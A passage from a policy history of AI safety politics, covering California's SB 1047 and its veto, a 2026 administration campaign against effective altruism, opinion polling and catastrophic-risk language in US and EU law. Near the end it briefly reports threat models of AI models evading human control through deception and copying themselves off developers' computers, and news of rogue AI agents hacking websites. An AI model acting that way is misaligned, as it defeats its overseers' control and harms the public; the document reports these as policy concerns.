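Hendrycks gave up the stake soon after the article appeared and said he would keep advising the company without pay. He challenged the billionaire investors who opposed the bill to prove their own motives were pure by doing the same. Giving up the stake removed his direct interest in the company's profits, although critics could fairly say he should have done so before lobbying began. Gray Swan was also linked to an opponent of the bill. Another of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board that August, the same month OpenAI came out against the bill.

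Supporters attacked their opponents' motives at least as freely. Revanur told the Assembly committee that big tech was fighting the bill through "destructive fearmongering", and Wiener complained of "scare tactics" about tiny start-ups. Wiener also wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator to reject claims that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee harm. Those claims were exaggerated but had some basis, because the bill then required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Only a developer who knowingly lied would have committed perjury, and the August amendments removed the clause.

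Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, received much the same treatment as Hendrycks. Li wrote in August that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research. Supporters of the bill pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up, World Labs. The investment was relevant to how far readers should trust Li's predictions, but anyone could assess the argument about academic research on its merits. People who thought the investment settled the matter could not consistently object when others said the same of Hendrycks's shares.

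### Polls for hire

Both sides also claimed public support. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, polled Californians three times that summer and found support rising from 59% to 70%. The Center for AI Safety commissioned a poll in which 77% supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce published a poll in which 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

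The wording of the questions explains most of the gap. The AI Policy Institute described a law that would require safety tests and hold developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions, without giving any argument against the bill. The Chamber's question gave no argument in favour and mentioned a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups that disobeyed bureaucrats, and warnings that jobs and investment would leave California.

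The Chamber's version was less accurate than the institute's. A second violation could have cost $30 million, but only for a developer that had spent over $100 million on computing for a single model, and few people would call such a developer a small start-up. The institute's version was closer to the bill's text but left out all of the bill's costs. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 and were reacting to the description they were given, so the majority for "safety tests" and the majority against "bureaucrats" could easily include the same people.

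These polls cannot show whether the bill's association with effective altruism hurt it, because the questions did not mention the movement or the sponsors. A pollster could have tested this by telling a random half of respondents who was behind the bill. The Chamber had every reason to mention the association if it expected this to turn voters against SB 1047, but it chose to mention jobs, fines and bureaucrats instead.

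### What officials put in writing

The two committee analyses named all three sponsors at the top, as such documents usually do, but neither mentioned effective altruism, Open Philanthropy or FTX. Both clearly favoured the sponsors. The April analysis quoted the pause letter and the one-sentence statement at length, and cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in support of the bill. The Chamber of Progress had told the committee that the bill made developers write "speculative fiction" about threats with no basis in reality. The staff replied that industry leaders and top academics had publicly said the opposite.

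The June analysis opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies and called the amended bill a "strong framework" against a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Few official documents have repeated the argument so directly. The staff should have noted that the group behind the one-sentence statement was also behind the bill, which meant the statement was not fully independent evidence for the bill. The signatures of Hinton and Bengio were still worth a good deal, since neither depended on that group.

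Legislators at the June hearing asked practical questions. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, asked what harm waiting would do, whether the state could hire enough experts, how long testing took, and whether Congress was working on something similar. Josh Hoover, a Republican, asked the bill's opponents what a better balance would look like. Patterson complained that he had not had time to hear from everyone the amendments would affect, but told Wiener, "I don't think what you're trying to accomplish is crazy." None of the three asked about the sponsors' donors. Patterson and Hoover were among three Republicans who then did not vote, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024).

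Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's Democratic chair, said that nobody had objected to her directly about the bill's definition of critical harm. She described disagreement over what to do about such harms and when, not over whether they were worth preventing.

Opposition from Democrats in Washington hurt the bill more. On 15 August eight members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They argued that the science of testing AI was too immature and that the bill would harm open-source development and put the state's economy at risk. The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Lofgren and Li. Neither statement mentioned effective altruism or the sponsors.

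Lofgren's silence about the donors is significant because she had more reason than most to know about them. She had signed the House letter about NIST's research grants while the press was covering RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy. In early August she complained to Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected misinformation, discrimination and job losses. The ethics camp had already made this objection about distraction before the FTX scandal.

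| Document | Names the sponsors | Mentions effective altruism or its donors | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee analysis, April | Yes | No | Vague definitions |
| Assembly committee analysis, June | Yes | No | Loopholes, audits, thresholds |
| Letter from eight members of Congress, August | No | No | Immature science, open source, the economy |
| Pelosi's statement, August | No | No | Small companies and universities |
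| Newsom's veto message, September | No | No | Size as a measure of risk |

Officials seldom put contempt for an advocate's friends into a formal letter, so its absence doesn't prove that nobody cared. A member of Congress could have heard that the bill came from a cult, decided to oppose it, and then written about open-source software. But politicians are usually willing to attack a bill's backers when they think it will help, as Ted Cruz was doing in Washington that summer. The Californians were all Democrats criticising another Democrat's bill, so they had a reason to be polite. They also had little reason to invent an objection if their real one was the sponsors' reputation, because as fellow Democrats they could have raised it with Newsom privately and said nothing in public.

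### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted the central claim of the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also called the bill well-intentioned, which comes close to defending its backers' motives.

Newsom objected to the bill's method. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's reply that Newsom was faulting the bill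 both for doing too little and for doing too much. The two complaints are in tension, since someone who worries mainly about small models would normally want to add them to the law rather than veto the rules for large ones.

Newsom's reasons for the veto closely resemble the industry's objections. In April the trade associations had written that small models could be more dangerous than large ones, and that California should let the federal AI Safety Institute finish its work first. In June the Chamber had objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. All three points appear in the veto message. The companies may have persuaded Newsom, or he may already have agreed with them. They had access to him, since Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of his. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) notes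 that the veto came amid strong resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI.

The state's economy gave Newsom his own reason to veto the bill, which he barely disguised. He began his veto message by saying that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state budget depends heavily on income tax from well-paid technology workers and investors. Twelve days before the veto, at a Salesforce conference, Newsom said he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers. Three of the eight members of Congress who wrote to him, Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, represented parts of Silicon Valley, so the same explanation fits them well. They might have objected to any bill that the valley's largest employers and investors disliked as much as this one.

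Newsom's career may also have influenced his decision. Many people expected him to run for president in 2028, and a candidate from California would want support from technology donors. However, he was willing to annoy the industry in other ways, and had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days on what he called specific, known risks. Those laws cost the leading developers much less than SB 1047 might have, so he may still have wanted to please donors. But signing them is consistent with his finding it easier to legislate on present harms than future ones.

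In his veto message, Newsom cited the federal AI Safety Institute as an example of policy "rooted in science and fact". Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, whose ties to effective altruism had made headlines that spring. Newsom's choice of example is hard to reconcile with a dislike of effective altruists. He either did not know about Christiano's ties or did not think they discredited the institute's work.

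Lobbying and the state's economy therefore explain the veto better than the sponsors' reputation does. They account for the timing, the wording and the geography of the opposition, and both would have been present if three different groups had sponsored the bill. The association may still have had an indirect effect, because founders and investors who read that effective altruists had written SB 1047 may have signed letters or called legislators more readily. Newsom would have noticed the volume of complaints without knowing the motive for each one. Nobody has measured this effect, and most of those founders also had a financial reason to complain.

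CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom for the veto and called efforts to promote AI safety "critical". The bill's three sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback and promised to keep working on legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Newsom recruited Li and other experts to help design what he called workable guardrails. He then convened a working group on the most powerful models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill on catastrophic risk by the same senator.

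## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism, 2026

Before 2026, most of the people who used effective altruism to discredit warnings about AI were journalists, investors and company executives. Ted Cruz was one of the few politicians who did so. Trump administration officials joined in during September 2026, less than a week after a warning about extinction reached a very large audience.

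### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was not spontaneous and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he meant a network of effective altruist billionaires, including Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, whom he accused of a $1 billion plot.

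The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to it. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, of which Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. The donors spent that money on studying or reducing existential risk, so the total includes research as well as publicity. When Sacks named Bankman-Fried, he was in prison and had stopped donating three years earlier.

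Sacks cited polling as evidence that the money had changed opinion. In it, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in many ways besides the presence of Open Philanthropy, so comparing the United States with other democracies where these donors spend little would be more informative. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not extinction. If the donors had shaped public opinion, more people would presumably worry about extinction. Adelstein added that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

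By then the industry had set up Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Gage (2026) explains in *The AI Factions* that its backers believe regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that they want one federal law to override state laws. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 Sacks had left his White House post and launched another AI super PAC.

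### From a resignation to a presidential post

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage of development that gives a model most of its abilities. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, quotes his farewell note, which said that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon added, "This is not a marketing stunt." His posts had 173 million views by 25 September, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

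Geoffrey Hinton was far more eminent than Coxon when he left Google in 2023, so Coxon's standing probably had little to do with the size of the reaction. Fortune (2026) attributed the difference to timing. In 2023 most people were still astonished by ChatGPT and nobody was campaigning against data centres, so Hinton's warning had to persuade people on its merits. Coxon's warning reached a public already angry about AI.

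Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out the same week. Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also supported finding ways to pace development of the most advanced AI. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had backed the idea in July.

Trump replied on Monday 14 September, telling Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). In a Truth Social post the same day, he compared the idea that AI would destroy humanity to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This question is hard to reconcile with the charge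 of regulatory capture. The post did not mention effective altruism, and the rest of it was about economic growth, China's refusal to slow down, and Google's interest in building in Finland.

An X account run by the Pentagon's technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared the post. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, according to Forlini. On 16 September, an account linked to the Pentagon posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist, captioned "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, *P(doom)*, 2026).

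Neither slogan contains a claim about AI. They are a clear case of poisoning the well, because someone who accepts that effective altruism is un-American has a reason to ignore the next warning before hearing it. They also showed Republican officials that agreeing with such a warning might hurt them politically.

Effective altruism was an easy target for this administration. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left, and notes that some have argued for open borders. The members were also mostly white and male, which critics on the left had criticized for years. But the administration also had reasons to oppose regulation that were unrelated to the movement. It feared losing ground to China and that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI companies had pushed up.

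Conservative writers, including those at HotAir, also brought up Anthropic's tie to Sam Bankman-Fried again, although the managers of his bankrupt exchange, FTX, had sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 to help repay customers.

### Who was spreading the attacks

Johnston tried to find out who was behind the posts. The study appeared in Model Republic, whose website links to the social media accounts of The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting criticism of AI safety advocates. Johnston then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the testing nonprofit METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.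 Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation.

Much of the posting came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or political operatives working for them. Johnston names Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the advocacy groups Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, and the *All-In* podcast. Some active accounts had no known ties to the industry, and a few belonged to people on the left who thought the warnings were industry hype.

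The study gives good reason to doubt that the backlash was purely spontaneous, but it can't show how much of the backlash the industry produced. Johnston chose the accounts because they were making these attacks, so they don't represent everyone who doubted the warnings. The same method might well have found many accounts with ties to effective altruist donors among those that promoted Coxon's posts. Posts would also rise suddenly if dozens of people who already disliked AI regulation read the same news on the same day. The liability argument doesn't belong with the others, because it is about policy and Josh Hawley made a version of it in 2023 while worrying about AI himself.

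Johnston concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism, but says the charge of running a campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". That is a fair reply to people who tell the public to follow the money, but it doesn't make them wrong about AI, just as Moskovitz's money didn't make his grantees wrong.

In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* provided better evidence of organised promotion. It reported that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money over the previous year to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not disclose payment. One post that did disclose it named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. However, many of the articles were about selling chips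 to China rather than the safety movement.

### The critics' case

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, was among the fiercest critics. Bolt (2026) reports his dismissal of AI doomerism in *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*. Sankar blamed effective altruism for needless panic and used the phrase "attempted coup", which Kanchwala took as a headline (*'Attempted Coup'*). The phrase makes most sense as a complaint that a few thousand people at AI companies and the foundations near them should not set the pace of a technology for everyone else. The 2023 pause letter had made the same complaint about "unelected tech leaders", but its signatories wanted a government to step in. Sankar also has a commercial interest, because Palantir sells software to the military and would lose business in a slowdown.

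Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects to proposals that would force AI companies to accept outside safety evaluators. It compares the evaluators to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation. In both cases, it argues, supposedly neutral specialists with partisan views used government ties and press pressure to become unaccountable overseers of an industry. Its main example is METR, which it calls Anthropic's favoured evaluator.

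If the law required companies to admit evaluators, an unelected private nonprofit could gain power over a product, and a company might pick an evaluator it expected to be lenient. Governments deal with the same problems in financial auditing by licensing auditors and limiting their ties to clients. The article also criticizes METR's chief executive for having argued for open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR can test a model.

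In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the student-run *Stanford Review*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to build public support for a government-enforced slowdown through political committees, charities, research groups and advocacy organisations. The critics are right that a lot of money was involved. Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterm elections, with $44.4 million coming from safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from the industry's side. But groups that want a law normally plan together, as trade associations did when they wrote jointly against SB 1047. Coordination would count against their warnings about AI only if the groups had invented the evidence or hidden who was paying for it.

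Duncan, a software engineer, focused more on character. His long essay is about the rationalist community, a movement that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and overlaps with effective altruism. He describes abusive psychological experiments, an interest in race science and a fondness for autocracy, and argues that this history matters because former members now want the public to trust them about AI. This history could be relevant to claims that rest on trust, such as Coxon's report of what his colleagues privately believe, but only if the person making the claim was involved in the abuses.

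Some critics of effective altruism fear AI themselves. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists can't be relied on to restrain the industry because they have grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and that "humanists" should take over the cause. Sacks made nearly the opposite complaint, that the movement was stifling the industry. Someone could agree with everything Williams says and become more worried about AI, so hostility to effective altruism is a poor measure of whether a person doubts the danger.

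### What the polls found

A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Forlini cites this as a sign that alarm had grown since the administration began its attacks, but the dates don't support that. News reports of the poll appeared on 16 September, two days after Trump's first "hoax" remarks, so most or all respondents had probably not heard the remarks when they answered.

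Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of respondents to an October AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast.

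Few of these questions have an exact match from before September. Pollsters had asked similar ones earlier in the year:

- In January, 59% of voters told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- In March, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question did not name AI.
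- Around the start of June, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues.

The change from 27% in June to 63% in September does not show a surge, because someone can see a moderate risk of a disaster without thinking it likely. The rise from 59% to 64% is small, and different pollsters asked different groups of people. Quinnipiac's question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives is the closest to a repeated one. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already found views becoming more negative. People's attention to AI probably changed more than their beliefs about it. Johnston cites the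 polling firm Blue Rose Research, which found that AI had gained more importance to the public in a week than in the whole previous year.

The growing gap between left and right is the clearest sign that politics affected belief. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares surveys from 2023 and September 2026.

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
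|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, but 17 points less worried three years later. Liberals had become more worried, while conservatives' concern had hardly changed. The attacks therefore did not make concern on the right collapse, though they may have kept it from rising. But two surveys three years apart can't show when the gap opened, and Trump had been championing the AI industry since early 2025.

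Opinion also differed widely by party. In a survey from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Respondents could as easily have taken "risks" to mean lost jobs as extinction.

These figures cannot isolate the effect of the attacks, because Trump replied to Coxon's warning only six days after it came. Anyone polled in late September had been exposed to both, as well as to the company leaders' appeals, news of AI agents hacking websites, and election advertising. An 8-point rise in concern, for example, could mean that the warnings raised it by 8 points and the attacks had no effect, or that the warnings raised it by 12 and the attacks lowered it by 4. The attacks may also have spread the warnings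 to people who had missed them.

Trump was telling his supporters that the danger from AI was a hoax while his officials were telling them that the people who warned of it were un-American. A Republican who stopped worrying may have believed Trump about AI and never have heard of effective altruism. Only an experiment that showed the Pentagon's slogan and Trump's claim to different groups could separate the two effects.

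Distrust of the people warning about AI did not always help the administration. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, several of whom were issuing the warnings. Yet 86% supported making those companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Many people evidently wanted the rules despite distrusting the executives. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

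### Congress after the warning

The warnings revived several bills. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their proposal for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they said that swarms of rogue AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. The reputation of any witness now mattered less, because they could point to events instead of relying on expert witnesses as they had in 2023.

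In the House, Ted Lieu, who had been unsure in 2023 whether the danger was real, promoted a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch." Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had signed the letter questioning NIST's grants to outside safety groups, championed a broad AI bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

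Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November election. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

The most likely route to a law was a negotiation in the Senate Commerce Committee between its chairman, Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz had investigated donor-funded AI advisers in 2024. On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce a bill the following week. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce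 secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This is close to the "reasonable care" in California's SB 1047.

Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, found that by 11 September, soon after the talks began, senators disagreed over how far the bill should go. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the bill, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared it would let the industry police itself. So some of the resistance came from people who took the danger seriously and thought the bill was too weak.

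The Pentagon's attack cannot have caused that disagreement, which was public three days before Trump's "hoax" remarks. Trump's opposition to regulation probably did make agreement harder. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cites it as a reason consensus was hard to reach, and a Republican senator had little to gain from a bill the president might veto. But Trump also opposed regulation for economic reasons, so his influence on the Senate does not show how much harm effective altruism's reputation did.

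Lack of time before the election was another obstacle. On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged the window for action before the election "essentially shut". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said the parties still had no agreement and any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress in January. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

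The administration did not treat all AI risk as a hoax. Hashim and Irwin reported that a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, met for the first time in October and commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The body also assigned Emil Michael, who a month earlier had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian, to set up a system for reporting AI incidents.

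## Catastrophic-risk language in laws and bills

Senators' talks on an AI safety bill stalled in September 2026. Almost four years earlier, Congress had enacted a law that defines existential risk as a risk of human extinction. Unlike speakers at a hearing, people who draft a law have to choose which harms to name and what someone must do about them.

### Extinction in a defence bill

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. The Senate homeland security committee approved it by voice vote in August, with Josh Hawley and Mitt Romney present. Congress later added a version to the annual defence bill, which became law on 23 December, six weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

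The enacted text, now in the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Its examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and "emerging technologies". It does not name AI, but the sponsors had AI in mind. A press release from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, warned of "AI systems gone awry". The committee's formal report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), mentioned only AI "being abused". It also cited a 2021 forecast by the U.S. National Intelligence Council that technological advances would both create and reduce existential risk.

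Congress softened the wording. The June version of the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) covered events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization". The final version omits "destroy". The committee's December report still used the word, so the deletion may have come after FTX's bankruptcy. But the final version kept the word "extinction" in its definition of existential risk, which anyone trying to distance Congress from Sam Bankman-Fried's causes would presumably have changed first.

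The Act sets no numerical threshold and requires nothing of companies. Within a year, and every ten years after that, the homeland security secretary must send Congress an assessment that includes expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) wrote the first assessment, which found that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade. Its discussion of AI covers "global human disempowerment" as well as nuclear war and pandemics.

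Members could vote for this provision without having any view on AI, because it was part of a defence bill they wanted to pass anyway. Its passage is therefore weak evidence of what they believed. Still, Congress was willing to enact the phrase "human extinction" at the height of the FTX scandal.

### Licences, a presidential order and a declaration

In July 2023 Richard Blumenthal spoke of "potentially even human extinction". The framework for an AI law that he and Hawley announced on 8 September used milder language. CSET lists its five headings as licensing, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. The most prominent harms in *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, are privacy violations and deepfakes.

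The framework gave examples instead of a numerical threshold. Companies would need a licence to develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year. The framework never became law. Blumenthal probably changed his language for tactical reasons. A licensing agency could help prevent a catastrophe whatever reason Congress gave for creating it, and a plan to protect children could attract senators who did not share his fear.

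President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, which RAND staff had helped to draft, included the loss-of-control argument. The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of how:

- making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
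- enabling powerful cyberattacks
- the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The order's legal basis gave its drafters a practical reason to use security terms. Congress had passed no law giving the president general power over AI developers, so the reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to secure industrial supplies for national defence. A rule made under that law had to connect AI to defence, regardless of which risks worried the drafters most.

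Two days later, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government highlighted the declaration's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". The declaration sets no threshold and imposes no legal duty. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader graded the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not say AI might take over or kill everyone. The endorsers included the United States and China, as well as India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, whose governments had little reason to care about an American dispute over effective altruism.

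### "Systemic risk" in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and could have a significant effect on the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

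That definition could cover widespread discrimination as easily as an engineered pandemic, so people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe could both support it. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, are more specific, and one repeats Bletchley's phrase about control and adds the risk of models that copy themselves. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the four systemic risks named in the code as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

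Negotiators settled these duties only weeks after the OpenAI crisis. The crisis may have damaged the loss-of-control argument in Brussels, but it did not stop them from putting the argument into law.

### How the Senate's language narrowed

In May 2024 Chuck Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap for AI legislation based on their Insight Forums, one of which was devoted to "doomsday scenarios". But Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) found only one mention of existential risk in the roadmap and its accompanying material, a note that some participants were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic. The roadmap imposed no thresholds or duties and left legislation to the usual committees.

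Roll Call suggested that the omission was partly because some in the industry called the fears overblown. Christina Montgomery of IBM had told a Schumer forum that she did not consider AI an existential risk. Omaar (2023), a sceptical think tank analyst, told the doomsday forum in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that it was misleading to claim that AI developers are playing God. Both disputed the danger itself rather than attacking the people who warned of it.

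Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had proposed a stronger framework in April, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify a federal body before training and get a licence before release. The licensing evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

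The senators said they wanted to put national security first while keeping American industry ahead of foreign rivals. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, Romney said the aim was to stop "foreign adversaries and bad actors" from misusing AI. But he also mentioned risks to "our humanity at large", and in June he complained to Roll Call that nobody had restricted actions with "existential" consequences. His own concerns seem to have been broader than the text he sponsored.

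The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, noticed the omission. In its comments to Romney's office, MIRI (2024) praised the framework as "an excellent first step" but warned that a very capable system could cause a catastrophe even if everyone using it meant well. It asked the senators to require tests of "model autonomy", such as whether a model would try to copy itself off its developer's computers. Developers would run these tests during training as well as before release, because a model could be dangerous before any customer used it.

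MIRI also thought the threshold would need to fall over time. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model that took 10²⁶ operations by using only an eighth as many (1.25 × 10²⁵), and would fall outside the rules.

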